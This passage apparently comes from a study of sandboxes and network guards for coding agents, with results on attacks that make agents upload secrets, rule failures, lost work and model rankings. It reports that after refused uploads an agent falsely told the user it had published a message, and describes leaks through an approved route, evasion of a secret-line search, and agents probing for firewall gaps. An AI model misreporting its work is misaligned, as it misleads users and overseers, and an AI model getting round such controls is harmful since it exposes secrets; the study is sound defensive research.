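|---|---|---|
| No controls | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
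| A guard that checks destinations but not content | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| A sandbox with no network | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard and sandbox, with approved requests sent from outside | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a search for lines from secret files | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

Cutting off the network stopped every attack and every upload. Reopening one approved route restored all the harmless work but also let four attacks send the secret to the approved service. Searching requests for complete lines from the secret files cut that number to two, both from one task in which the agent sent the secret without its variable name.

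A small follow-up tested a rule that permitted only one fixed public message. The first version blocked both attacks but also rejected both harmless uploads, because the agent had written a line break in an unexpected form. A more tolerant version let the harmless uploads through and still blocked the attacks. Much of the lost work therefore came from a badly written rule, which a developer can fix without reopening the leak. The study is too small to give reliable rates, but it shows how one exception can restore useful work and also reopen a leak.

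After each of the four refusals under the first version, the agent told the user it had published the message. Developers should check the firewall's log or the receiving service before believing such a claim.

### Friction, preparation and the choice of agent

An average loss of 14 points means that about one run in seven fails because of the restrictions. A developer who keeps seeing this may well switch the sandbox off and lose its protection. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026) describes a similar problem in companies. When security teams refuse requests to use agents, employees adopt them unofficially, and the company can't monitor them. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from that argument, but it is a plausible account of how people react to a tool that gets in their way. The large fall in permission prompts that Anthropic reported for its sandbox matters because developers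 who are interrupted less have less reason to switch it off.

Much of the loss is predictable. Success fell only from 73.8 to 71.8 percent on the 50 tasks whose reference solution still worked under the strict policy, but from 70.3 to 54.5 percent on the other 32 solvable tasks. A team can reduce the loss by running its own build and test scripts under the planned restrictions to see what breaks, then installing the missing software before an agent starts work. The restrictions should then have little effect on the bug fix in the running example, because `npm install` writes to the project folder and downloads from a host on the allowlist.

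An agent that copes with refusals is also worth paying for, since it gives people less reason to remove the controls. On the 82 solvable tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Grok 4.5 in Grok Build each passed 79.3 percent of strict runs, the best result in the study. Each pass through the tasks cost $51.67 with Sol and $75.64 with Grok 4.5. But persistence can also weaken security, because an agent that tries ten ways to install a compiler may try ten ways to reach a blocked host, and one of them could be a gap in the firewall. The best agent for a restricted machine would look for a permitted route and report honestly when it can't find one, which a success rate doesn't measure.

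These rankings are also becoming outdated. On the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 57.7 percent for Astra and 37.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody seems to have published Boundary-Bench results for Astra or other recent models. A team can run the comparison itself. For Sol, one pass at the unrestricted level and one at the strict level cost about $104 in model use.
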